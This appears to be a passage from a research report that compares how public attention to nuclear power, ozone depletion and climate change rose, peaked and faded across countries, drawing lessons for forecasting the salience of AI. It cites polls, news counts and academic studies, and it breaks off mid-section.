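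Latré and colleagues used reactors under construction as a sign that nuclear power was already politically salient, and found that support for it fell more in countries that were building them. The effect disappeared when China and Russia were excluded. With 40 or so countries and a single accident, a few unusual cases can determine which national traits appear to matter. Forecasters who adjust a base rate for a country's wealth, press or geography should expect the same problem.

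Past responses were somewhat better predictors. In the 11 countries with data on both accidents, Bauer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the response to Chernobyl and the response to Fukushima. With so few countries, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96. They attribute the correlation to cultural memory, the images and stories a society uses to make sense of a new accident. It might equally reflect stable differences in parties or movements. The response to Three Mile Island didn't predict the response to either later accident, so the pattern may appear only after a shock as large as Chernobyl. By their measure, the median shift in opinion after Chernobyl was about twice the shift after Fukushima and three times the shift after Three Mile Island.

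Overall support had begun to recover by the time of a later Ipsos poll, in which NS Energy reported 45% in favor across 24 countries, up from 38% in April 2011. GlobeScan's chairman remarked on how little the accident had affected British and American views when introducing *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), the company's 23-country poll from that summer.

Poortinga (2014) found that British opposition to nuclear power dropped after the Fukushima accident. He suggests that Britons blamed the accident on an earthquake and tsunami of a kind they didn't expect at home, and that some environmentalists had begun to defend nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. For example, the journalist George Monbiot announced ten days after the accident that he now supported nuclear power.

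### France: attention and support rise together

France has the best data on attention. Brouard and colleagues counted the articles in Le Monde that mentioned both "energy" and "nuclear". From 2006 until the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the newspaper never ran more than 44 in a month. It ran 131 that month, and coverage stayed fairly high until June before returning to its usual summer level.

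In November 2011 the count rose again, to 102, this time for domestic reasons. The Socialists and the Greens disagreed about nuclear power while negotiating an alliance for the 2012 presidential election, and President Nicolas Sarkozy's party saw a chance to divide them. Until then the big French parties had mostly agreed to support nuclear power or avoid the subject. Brouard and colleagues describe the 2012 race as the first national campaign in more than 50 years in which nuclear power was a major issue.

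While the issue was this prominent, support for nuclear power rose from 50% in October 2011 to 58% in December, 61% in February and March, and 66% in May 2012. Brouard and colleagues attribute the rise to a shift in news coverage from risk to economics. In March 2011, articles about risk outnumbered articles about jobs, prices and industry by 43. The economic articles were ahead by May and June, and dominated from November.

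Some of the increase may have been an ordinary rebound, since the Ipsos figures show support recovering across the 24 countries as a whole. But the timing favors the campaign explanation. A rebound should have been fastest at the start, whereas Brouard and colleagues' monthly index was fairly flat from March to November 2011 and then rose 14 points by March 2012.

Question wording could matter as much as any of this. In the week after the accident, a survey for the power company EDF found 42% of the French in favor of the Green party's call to stop nuclear production. A survey for the Greens found 70% in favor of stopping, but most of those people chose a gradual exit over 25 to 30 years.

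### Why Germany closed its reactors and France kept them

In the autumn of 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors. Three days after the Fukushima tsunami in March 2011, she suspended the extension. At the end of June, parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut down in April 2023. France kept its 58 reactors and, in June 2011, announced a billion euros for new nuclear technology.

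The amount of protest doesn't explain the difference. Brouard and colleagues note that French protests between 1977 and 1981 were at least as large as West German ones. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), looked instead at what protesters could reach. He compared four countries on how open their political systems were to new demands, and on how well their governments could carry out a policy once they had chosen it:

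- **France** had a closed system and a strong government. Activists had few ways in, and the state built its reactors anyway.
- **West Germany** had a closed system and a weaker government. The main parties ignored the movement, but courts and state governments could block individual plants.
- **Sweden** had an open system and a strong government, so the conflict moved into parties, elections and a referendum.
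- **The United States** had an open system and a weaker government. Opponents used licensing hearings and lawsuits, which delayed plants and raised their cost.

Kitschelt's account uses two variables to explain four countries, so it could fit almost any outcome, and he wrote it before Chernobyl. But it does explain why a similar level of protest left a stronger movement in Germany, where a blocked plant gave activists a victory to build on.

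Activists across Western Europe interpreted Chernobyl in much the same way, yet protest grew in some countries and not in others. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) argued that such framing takes hold where there is a political opening, for example a sympathetic party or a divided government. On this view, French activists in 2011 had arguments but lacked an ally with enough power to act on them.

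Press coverage of the accident also differed between countries. *Framing Fukushima* (Kepplinger and Lemke, 2014) compared two quality newspapers and the main television news programs in each of Germany, Switzerland, France and Britain. A summary by the European Journalism Observatory describes enormous differences in the amount of coverage during the first four weeks. Latré and colleagues, drawing on the same research, add that countries differed in how strongly journalists stressed the tsunami as the cause. A high share of German newspaper articles discussed what the accident meant for Germany, while British papers discussed its meaning for Britain much less.

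It is hard to say how much the reporting changed opinion. Germans had already argued about reactors for 35 years and had a law only a few months old to argue about, so editors had an obvious reason to commission domestic articles.

The electoral calendar probably mattered at least as much. Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed for decades, voted on March 27, sixteen days after the tsunami. The Greens won 24% and then led a state government for the first time. The main opposition parties had legislated a phase-out when they governed together in the early 2000s, so Merkel was returning to an earlier policy. In France, the next national election was more than a year away, and the incumbent defended nuclear power when it came.

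Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, used newswires, surveys, legislation and editorials to follow 12 democracies for two years after the accident. They concluded that policy is more likely to change when intense protest matches what the public wants and has the backing of major political allies, and that intense protest is more likely where opponents can draw on an existing debate and existing organizations. Germany fits both conditions, but Bernardi and colleagues derived these hypotheses from the 12 cases and offer them for future research, so Germany's fit isn't independent confirmation.

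Even in Japan, the accident didn't settle policy. All of the country's reactors were offline by May 2012, and large crowds protested outside the prime minister's office that summer. The government reopened energy policy to public consultation. According to *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, one advisory committee of 25 included eight outspoken critics of nuclear power, an unprecedented number. In September the cabinet announced that it aimed to end nuclear power in the 2030s. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had built the nuclear program, won the December election, and by 2014 official policy again described nuclear power as an important source of electricity. The issue was highly salient, but opponents of nuclear power had no lasting ally in government.

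### The slower route through local disputes

Most people who campaigned against reactors began by opposing one particular reactor. In February 1975, winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the building site of a planned plant at Wyhl, in the southwestern German state of Baden-Württemberg. A court halted construction in 1977, and the state eventually gave up the project. The same state elected the Greens in 2011. Uekoetter (2012) treats Merkel's decision as the last step in Germany's long move away from nuclear power.

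Other countries had similar disputes. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people at the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. In Brittany, residents of Plogoff fought a planned plant until François Mitterrand canceled it in 1981. It was the only French project to end that way at the time. In 1996 the Japanese town of Maki voted against a plant, and the company withdrew its plan seven years later.

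Local opposition to nuclear power can grow steadily without a disaster. In the United States, it reached 60% around the time of Three Mile Island, after most of the increase had already happened, and 70% in May 1986. When Bauer and colleagues sorted their poll archive by type of question, questions about plants in the respondent's own area drew the least favorable answers, and general questions about nuclear energy drew the most favorable.

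National polls can therefore miss an issue's early growth. A dispute at one site involves too few people to register in a most-important-problem survey, but it leaves behind lawyers, sympathetic scientists and experienced organizers who are ready when an accident happens. Local disputes over data centers may be doing something similar for AI. Siting conflicts don't always produce a national movement, though, as France shows.

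### How long attention took to peak

The table below gives the time from an early expert warning to the peak of attention. Only the French figures for 2011 come from a monthly count of articles. The dates for the other countries come from political milestones, so those durations are approximate and probably too long, since governments tend to keep working on an issue after the public has lost interest.

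The starting dates are a matter of judgment. If the American count began in 1971, when a group of American scientists publicly criticized reactors' emergency cooling systems, the lag would be eight years instead of 22. France had large protests two years after its scientists' appeal, but press attention peaked much later.

Each country's lag mostly measures the time until the next big accident. Sweden is a partial exception, because nuclear power had already decided elections there. The seven rows aren't independent, since three accidents account for all of them, and treating them as separate cases would make a base rate look far more certain than it is.

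| Country | Early expert warning | Peak and trigger | Lag | How long the peak lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1957: official study of a worst-case accident | Spring 1979, Three Mile Island | 22 years | About 7 months, until a presidential commission reported |
| Sweden | Early 1970s: physicist Hannes Alfvén | 1979–80, Three Mile Island and the referendum | About 7 years | About 12 months |
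| West Germany | 1977: expert testimony in the Wyhl case | Spring 1986, Chernobyl | 9 years | Unclear |
| Britain | 1976: royal commission report on nuclear waste | Spring 1986, Chernobyl | 10 years | Unclear |
| Germany | 1977, as above | March 2011, Fukushima | 34 years | About 4 months, until parliament voted for the phase-out |
| France | 1975: appeal by 400 scientists | March 2011, Fukushima | 36 years | About 4 months, with a second peak in November |
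| Japan | 1997: seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi | March 2011, Fukushima | 14 years | Up to 21 months, until the December 2012 election |

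## How the ozone layer reached the political agenda

The ozone layer is a thin band of gas 10 to 20 miles above the ground that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody could see or feel it thinning, and no disaster like Chernobyl drew attention to the danger. The public learned of it only from scientists, so the case is useful for thinking about risks that people can't observe.

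Attention to the ozone layer rose twice, after a scientific paper in 1974 and another in 1985. Pollsters don't seem to have tracked ozone as a separate answer to the most-important-problem question in any of the countries that mattered most, so evidence of salience has to come from sales figures, news story counts and a few one-off polls.

### The spray-can scare, 1974 to 1978

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap and non-toxic, in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a chain reaction.

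Some Americans had already heard of the ozone layer. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* (Morrisette, 1989) traces the political issue to a debate about supersonic airliners in the early 1970s. In 1971, scientists estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, petitioned the federal government to ban CFC sprays. The Consumer Product Safety Commission refused in July 1975, by three votes to two. By then Oregon had passed its own ban, and Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, had said it would stop using CFCs. The company, now SC Johnson, calls this a worldwide ban in *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*. Press reports at the time said the ban left out Britain, where about 20% of the company's aerosol business depended on CFCs,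 compared with less than 5% in the United States.

Consumers moved faster than regulators. According to *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout* (Resources, about 1977), world use of CFCs fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, with the entire drop in the United States. Americans accounted for about half of world use, so their use must have fallen by roughly 30% in a year. Spray cans took a little over half of American CFCs. If the whole fall came from sprays, Americans cut their use of CFCs in sprays by about half, which is close to the figure in Sunstein (2007), *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. The recession of 1974–75 may explain some of the fall.

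Sunstein gives two reasons for the response. Skin cancer is easy to imagine, and giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice. The second reason limits what a forecaster can infer from the sales figures. They are better evidence of salience than survey answers because people changed what they bought, but they don't show that anyone would have given up a refrigerator or changed their vote.

The US government then acted sooner than its scientific advisers thought necessary. In September 1976 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that continued CFC use would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, with a range of 2% to 20%. It also concluded that waiting two years to regulate would make almost no difference. Within a month, federal agencies began announcing plans to phase out CFC sprays, and the final ban came in March 1978. Industry had mostly switched to other propellants by then.

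### Why most other countries waited

On January 23, 1978, Sweden became the first country to announce a ban on CFC sprays, according to EarthSky. Norway and Canada followed. None of the three was a major CFC producer, so a ban cost them little. It is unclear how much their voters cared.

Sunstein writes that the public in the larger European countries was relatively indifferent and that the costs looked higher. Sprays accounted for 73% of the European Community's sales of the two main CFCs in 1976, compared with 48% in the United States. Britain had a valuable export trade in the chemicals, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. British and French officials also suspected that the Americans were using the ozone issue to sabotage Concorde, their supersonic airliner.

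West Germany wanted strong European rules by the late 1970s, but the Community's members had to agree unanimously, and Britain and France refused. In 1980 the members settled on a freeze in CFC production capacity. European plants were running at about two-thirds of capacity, so output could still grow by half. Japan also argued for waiting until the science was firmer.

Attention in the United States faded after the ban. A campaign to restrict other uses of CFCs failed, partly because the Reagan administration disliked regulation and partly because the estimates of damage kept falling. The National Academy's estimate fell from 16.5% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. In 1982 The New York Times ran about 20 stories on ozone depletion. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that ten leading newspapers in four countries together ran fewer than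 that in every other year from 1977 to 1985.

Meanwhile the problem was getting worse again. Reporting companies' output of the two main CFCs peaked at 812,522 metric tons in 1974, fell below 600,000 in 1982 and was back up to 806,476 by 1987 (McDonald 1989, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*). Downs's model predicts this kind of gap between a problem and the attention it gets.

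### The hole and the treaty, 1985 to 1990

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been dropping sharply every spring. They measured a loss of about 40% since 1957. American satellites had passed over the same area for years, but their software discarded readings that far outside the expected range.

Nobody had predicted anything like the ozone hole, and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs, air movements or the solar cycle had caused it. This disagreement mattered less politically than one might expect. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the image of a "hole" drew attention that a gradual decline never could have.

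In September 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced its support for international limits. Serious negotiations began that December. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for an immediate freeze on CFCs, a prompt cut of at least 50% and their eventual elimination. The president's economic advisers concluded that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998.

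The best evidence on the cause of the hole came after the treaty was signed. Results from research flights over Antarctica, which tied the ozone loss to chlorine, appeared within a month. The Senate unanimously ratified the treaty on March 14, 1988, and an international panel confirmed the next day that CFCs were to blame. DuPont announced that month that it would stop making the chemicals. In June 1990, in London, the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrialized countries by 2000.

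In a US poll from December 1987 and January 1988, ozone ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, according to Dialogue Earth. Fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it. The poll measured concern rather than salience, and compared ozone only with other environmental problems, so ozone's share of answers to an open question about the country's biggest problem was probably tiny. In 1992, Reason's *The Hole Story* cited a poll in which 94% of Americans had heard that the ozone layer was thinning, but awareness is also weak evidence of how people would vote.

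Dialogue Earth concludes that governments acted without public pressure or even much public awareness. That goes too far for the United States, because the news counts start in 1977, after the spray-can scare had already raised public concern, and stop in 1985, the year scientists reported the ozone hole. The conclusion seems about right for most other countries.

### Foreign pressure

American officials and campaigners did much to raise the issue abroad. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, describes how the US government had its ambassadors lobby other governments and sent scientists to make the case. The Natural Resources Defense Council also started campaigns in Europe and Japan, where local environmental groups had been largely passive.

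In Britain these efforts produced television interviews, press articles and questions in Parliament. They annoyed the British government so much that in April 1987 it asked the State Department to restrain the campaigners. British policy changed after Montreal. In 1988 Friends of the Earth threatened a boycott of CFC sprays, and the large aerosol makers promised to stop making them. In March 1989 the government hosted an international conference on saving the ozone layer.

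West Germany's actions are harder to explain by public attention. Grundmann found only two reports on the subject in the German press in the weeks before the Montreal meeting, compared with eight in The New York Times alone. Yet West Germany had favored controls for years, and its parliament set up a commission on protecting the atmosphere soon after the treaty.

Japan's cabinet finished a bill to apply the treaty in March 1988, and it went further than the American rules by requiring companies to reduce emissions of the CFCs they used. Japan used almost half of its CFCs for cleaning, mostly of electronic parts, so the law affected one of the country's main export industries. No opinion data suggest that Japanese voters had asked for the law.

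China and India stayed out of the treaty at first. McDonald reported in 1989 that they seemed to be waiting to see what help poorer countries would get in switching to substitutes. Starting in 1990, the treaty banned members from importing CFCs from nonmembers. The London meeting created a fund of $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Money and trade rules explain their decisions much better than public attention does.

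### Why the ozone hole made news

American coverage of ozone in the late 1980s was part of a broader rise in environmental coverage. Mazur and Lee (1993), in *Sounding the Global Alarm*, found that The New York Times and a few other national news organizations, along with their sources, put the global environment on the American agenda in those years. Nobody seems to have planned this. Several problems with different constituencies became big stories at about the same time, and each drew attention to the others.

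Mazur later wrote that the heavy coverage ran from 1987 to 1990 and also dealt with climate change, rainforest destruction and species extinction. Experts had known about all of these hazards for years. Other countries soon took them up, and coverage fell after 1990.

Ozone and climate change seem to have drawn attention to each other, at least for a while, which complicates the picture of issues competing for limited room in the news. A forecaster who counts them as two independent cases of rising attention is therefore partly counting the same event twice. The treaty came near the start of the wave of attention, so it can't have been a response to the peak.

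The sociologist Sheldon Ungar asked why ozone drew more public concern than global warming, which also got attention during the hot summer of 1988. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) and related papers from 1998 on, he assumes that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more. He argues that people could still grasp the ozone problem because it fitted images they already had from popular culture, of a shield around the earth with a hole that lets in harmful rays. The danger was also personal, since anyone who sunbathed could get skin cancer, and it gave people something to talk about and do. Global warming had no comparable image, and it was much less clear whom it would harm.

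Research that Grundmann cites offers some support for this. It found that Americans tended to understand the greenhouse effect as part of the ozone hole problem. But the two issues Ungar compares differ in many ways, including the cost of fixing them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the metaphor. The first American scare also came a decade before anyone had heard of a hole, and German editors had the same image but ran almost nothing on it before the Montreal Protocol. A simple image probably makes a surge of attention more likely without determining where or when it occurs.

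### What produced the treaty

Political scientists disagree about this, and the answer affects how much weight forecasters should give to public salience.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Peter Haas credits an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about causes and evidence and want the same policy. Its members included atmospheric scientists at universities and NASA, as well as officials in the State Department. They informed governments and CFC producers, persuaded individual decision-makers and in some places controlled the channels through which decisions passed.

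Grundmann doubts that expert consensus was the driving force. In the early 1980s six bodies issued separate assessments of ozone, and opponents of regulation used the differences between them. A single international assessment appeared only in 1986. He gives more weight to scientists who campaigned openly and to the public concern they helped create, though his own count of German articles suggests there was little such concern in Germany.

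Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) emphasizes how people framed the science. She argues that facts don't turn into policy by themselves, and that the people who interpret them for politicians have a good deal of power. The ozone hole made precaution look sensible before scientists could say what had caused it. The timing supports her on this point, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the cause was settled. Haas could reply that the experts he describes already believed the CFC theory and needed only a political opportunity to act on it.

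The remaining candidate explanation is industry. Sunstein links the change in American companies' position in 1986 to their progress on substitutes, relying on Parson's standard history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). In Maxwell and Briscoe's slightly different account, DuPont's chemists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding the research because the substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much and customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were legal. CFCs had become barely profitable, partly because the spray-can ban had left American producers with too much capacity. By 1986 DuPont expected strict domestic regulation anyway, and a global limit would create a market for the new chemicals. Litfin called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because "without regulation there could be no substitutes", and perhaps no regulation without the promise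 of substitutes.

I think industry's interests best explain why the treaty was possible, because European and American producers had the same science but took opposite positions. Those interests explain the timing less well. DuPont expected regulation because scientists, officials and campaigners were pushing for it, and the ozone hole made them push harder.

### Strong policy with little salience

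Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before ozone had reached 10% in a most-important-problem survey, so a forecaster in 1985 who expected them to wait for that threshold would have failed to predict the agreement. Governments seem to have been able to act despite the low salience because only a few companies made ozone-depleting chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and the costs to consumers were small.

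In 1977 the earlier scare also led Congress to give the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate anything it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger the public. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued under that law in 1984, when few people were paying attention. A brief rise in salience in the United States therefore helped to produce rules in many other countries a decade later.

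Ozone is an unusually favorable case, and people study it because it succeeded. Salience still matters, since governments did very little where it was low and the costs were high, as in Britain before 1987.

### Lags by country

The table counts from the June 1974 paper to the first law or treaty commitment limiting CFCs.

| Country | First limit | Lag | What mainly moved it | Evidence of public attention |
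|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | January 1978, spray ban announced | 3.5 years | Unclear; low cost | No series |
| United States | March 1978, spray ban | Almost 4 years | Consumers and campaigners, then officials and DuPont | Spray use fell by about half in 1975; 14th of 28 environmental problems in 1987–88 |
| West Germany | 1980, European capacity freeze | 6 years | Government | Two press reports before Montreal |
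| Britain | 1980, European capacity freeze | 6 years | American pressure, then campaigners and industry | No series |
| Japan | 1988, law applying the treaty | 14 years | The treaty and American pressure | No series |
| China | 1991, joined the treaty | 17 years | Aid and trade rules | No series |
| India | 1992, joined the treaty | 18 years | Aid and trade rules | No series |

The median lag is six years if the European freeze counts. But the freeze restrained almost nobody. Without it, the dates for West Germany and Britain move to 1988, when the European Community adopted binding cuts, and the median lag becomes 14 years.

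These are lags to policy. The lag to a peak in attention can be estimated only for the United States, where it was about a year the first time, compared with 22 years for nuclear power. The other countries shouldn't be included in a base rate as censored cases, because a case is censored only if somebody was measuring attention and it hadn't crossed the threshold.

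## How concern about climate change rose and fell across countries

Public attention to climate change peaked around 1989, in 2006–07 and in 2019–21, making it the best record of what happens after a first peak fades. Fossil fuels have also been harder to regulate than the chemicals that deplete ozone, because thousands of companies sell them and nearly everyone burns them. Governments have had to ask voters to accept costs, so public attention has mattered more.

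Most pollsters group climate change with pollution and the environment. This matters most for the first peak, because some people who named the environment in 1989 were thinking of ozone, acid rain or rainforests.

### Britain

Britain has the longest monthly record. About a third of Britons named the environment as an important issue in the summer of 1989, soon after the Green Party won 15% of the British vote in the European election. That share then fell for most of the 1990s. Ipsos's chart of the years since 1999 marks smaller peaks in November 2000, after widespread flooding, and in January 2007, when gales killed nine people.

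Ipsos' labels show what was happening at the time but don't establish a cause. The January 2007 peak also came a few months after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and economist Nicholas Stern's report for the British government on the costs of climate change.

Concern about climate change in Britain peaked at 40% in November 2021, when Glasgow hosted the UN climate summit. By April 2026 it had fallen to 5%, the lowest since August 2016. Ipsos' *Immigration remains Britain's biggest issue as concern about climate change* (2026) put it at 13% in August, up five points in a month, and at 38% among Green Party supporters. With samples of about 1,000 people, the monthly rise is too large to be sampling noise. Ipsos did the August interviews during a 37-day heatwave, while wildfires burned elsewhere in Europe.

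The August score was the highest since February 2024, so the February 2024 score was probably 13% or slightly more. If the baseline is 5%, the excess halved about every 13 months between the Glasgow summit and February 2024. That is close to the roughly 15 months for opinion on nuclear power after Chernobyl. But the calculation uses only two readings, and the first was taken during the summit, so the fall was probably faster at the start and slower later.

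### The United States

American polls give three very different pictures of climate change in 2026, depending on the question.

When Gallup asked an open-ended question about the most important problem, 1% of respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change in every month from April to September 2026, and fewer than 0.5% did in January and March. The share was only slightly higher in the months up to spring 2025, mostly 1% or 2% (Gallup, 2025).

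Gallup also asks Americans how much they worry about global warming. The share who worried "a great deal" was 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, a research summary from The Journalist's Resource. In March 2026 it was 44%, slightly above the 2007 peak (UPI, 2026).

In Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*, respondents chose their top three issues from a list. Between 26% and 28% chose climate change from 2022 to 2024, and 14.5% did in 2026. The share choosing "political conflict" went from 27% to exactly zero, so the list may have changed between surveys, and the size of the drop for climate change is uncertain.

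| Question | Earlier reading | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup: worry "a great deal" about global warming | 41% in 2007, 28% in 2010 | 44% |
| Research!America: among the three most serious issues, from a list | 26% in 2024 | 14.5% |
| Gallup: most important problem, open question | 1–2% in most readings up to spring 2025 | 1% or less |

A forecaster who relied on the worry question would conclude that climate change is as prominent as ever. Answers to the open question suggest that it hardly affects American politics, which fits the 2026 campaign better. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the issue stayed in the background behind prices, conflict in the Middle East and AI, although more than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that it was a very or moderately big problem.

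### Germany, Australia and the European Union

In Germany the environment was a leading issue in the late 1980s, until reunification and unemployment pushed it aside. It returned in 2019, when the Greens won 20.5% in the European election. By September of that year, more than half of respondents in the Politbarometer, a regular poll for the broadcaster ZDF, named climate and the environment as one of the country's most important problems. The pandemic displaced the issue in March 2020. It was back in first place before the September 2021 election, two months after floods killed more than 180 people in western Germany. Migration and the economy dominated the 2025 campaign, and the Greens fell to 11.6%, from 14.7% in 2021.

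Australia's best-known polling series measures willingness to act rather than salience. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, asks whether global warming is a serious and pressing problem that justifies action now, even at significant cost. Agreement was 68% in 2006, 36% in 2012 and 61% in 2019. It slipped to 56% in March 2020, just after the worst bushfire season in decades and as the pandemic was arriving. By 2025 it was about 50%.

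In the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey, people choose up to two issues facing the EU from a list. About a quarter chose the environment and climate change in late 2019, which put it second to immigration, and the share was similar in 2021. By 2025 war, security and immigration all ranked higher. The Greens' group in the European Parliament won 74 seats in 2019 and 53 in 2024.

The declines after 2021 therefore happened in several places at once, so no single national government or party can explain them. The first explanation to consider is competition from other problems.

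### Recessions, wars and inflation

In Britain, both recent peaks in concern about climate change ended in an economic shock. The economy became the top issue in September 2008, twenty months after the climate peak of January 2007. The second peak, around the Glasgow summit, was followed by Russia's invasion of Ukraine and then inflation, which 54% of Britons named as an issue in August 2022, the highest share since 1980. Ipsos lets people name several issues, so those who named inflation could still name climate change, but people may stop at two or three.

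Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen tested the effect of the economy on environmental concern within the United States in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010). When unemployment rose in a state, its residents made fewer Google searches for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", and they became less likely to say that warming was happening. In California, fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue in counties where unemployment rose. This last measure is the closest to salience as this reference uses the word. Comparing states and counties helps to rule out national events as the explanation, because those events reach places with high and low unemployment alike.

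Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal reached a similar conclusion in *Declining public concern about climate change* (2012), which attributes most of the American decline after 2008 to the Great Recession. They also found that European opinion followed economic conditions, which helps separate the effect of the recession from that of the Republican Party.

Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz disagreed in a 2017 study, which followed the same Americans from 2008 to 2011 and found little sign that people whose local economy got worse became less convinced about climate change. Changes in what politicians said fitted the data better. Following the same people is a stronger design than comparing separate samples, but the study started in 2008 and missed the beginning of the decline.

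Neither explanation fully fits the timing. American concern started to wane in late 2007, a year before the financial collapse (Brulle and Jenkins 2012, *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*). And the sharpest drop was in 2008, before Republicans' campaign against the Senate climate bill in the second half of 2009. The economy probably caused much of the decline in 2008, and politicians more of it afterward.

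### What moved American concern from 2002 to 2010

The most cited attempt to separate these causes is *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012). No pollster had asked one climate question often enough to track concern over time, so they combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern from January 2002 to December 2010. They then tested whether the index moved with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, signals from politicians, campaigning for and against climate action, the state of the economy, and war.

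- **Politicians** had the largest effect. Concern rose with congressional Democrats' statements in favor of action and fell with Republicans' votes against environmental bills.
- **The economy** also had a large effect. Unemployment rose and output fell as concern declined.
- **News coverage** mattered, but the amount of coverage itself depended mostly on politicians and the economy. Its effect on opinion wore off quickly.
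- **Scientific information** had a minimal effect. Routine research papers had none, and major reports and articles in popular science magazines had a slight one.
- **Campaigning** mostly did nothing measurable. The exception was *An Inconvenient Truth*, which raised concern strongly for about a year.
- **Extreme weather** had no effect on national opinion, whether the measure was drought, heat, floods or hurricanes.

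Nine years of quarterly data give only 36 observations, which is few for testing so many factors. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's level of concern to their model, none of the factors remained statistically significant. They argue, citing methodological work, that this version of the model is wrong for data like theirs and can hide real effects. Still, the size of any one effect remains uncertain.

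Politicians may also have been following voters. Republicans in Congress voted against environmental bills more often from 2008 to 2010, when their voters were becoming more hostile to climate policy. Quarterly data can't easily show whether politicians or voters changed first.

Carmichael and Brulle, two of the same researchers, later extended the period to 2013 in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*. They again found that politicians mattered most and that scientific information had no effect, but this time weather did have an influence.

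### Weather and protests

Extreme weather may affect individuals' concern about climate change more than it affects the national average. In *Extreme Weather Events and Climate Change Concern* (2016), David Konisky and colleagues matched a large American survey to records of storms, floods and heat. People who had lived through more extreme weather expressed a little more concern, but only if the weather was recent. A flood hits one region at a time, so its effect on concern could easily be too small to see in national figures. The British heatwave of 2026 lasted more than a month and affected most of the country, which may be why its effect showed up in a national poll.

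Protests have effects of a similar size. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used a German household survey that interviews people all year. They identified 17 climate protests between 2016 and 2020 that made the evening news on the two main public broadcasters, and compared people interviewed in the days before each protest with people interviewed in the days after, 24,535 responses in all. Because the interview dates had nothing to do with the protests, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

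The share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the two weeks after a protest. Most of the change came from people who had said they weren't concerned at all, and the share who were very concerned didn't clearly rise. For comparison, Brehm and Gruhl cite earlier work that found an unusually hot or dry spell raised environmental concern by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

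Blockades of coal mines and roads raised concern by 1.6 points and the Fridays for Future school strikes raised it by 1.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Brehm and Gruhl found no group in which concern fell, and the estimated increase among right-leaning respondents was 3.0 points. Protests raised concern most where it was low beforehand, and the effect shrank by about 1.4 points for every ten additional points of prior concern.

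These results have two limitations as evidence for a forecast about AI. Brehm and Gruhl studied only protests that reached the evening news, so the average protest presumably raises concern by less. They also measured concern in Germany when 81% of people were already concerned in 2015, so the 1.2-point increase does little to explain how climate change went from a minor problem to the one Germans named most often.

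The rise in salience in 2019 probably depended more on the effects of the protests. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, found that the Greens gained more votes where more young people had joined the strikes. Politicians and local newspapers in those places also paid more attention to climate change. The pandemic then stopped the marches. Bitschnau (2024), in *Seeking attention, provoking reactance*, dates the end of the Fridays for Future period in Western Europe to early 2020, after which smaller and more radical groups took over.

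### Why summits predict coverage better than exposure

If the public reacted mainly to danger, newspapers should cover climate change most in the countries it threatens most. Schmidt and colleagues tested this with 152,125 articles from 27 countries. They compared coverage with each country's past damage from extreme weather, projected vulnerability in 2030, targets under the Kyoto Protocol (the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions) and dependence on fossil fuels.

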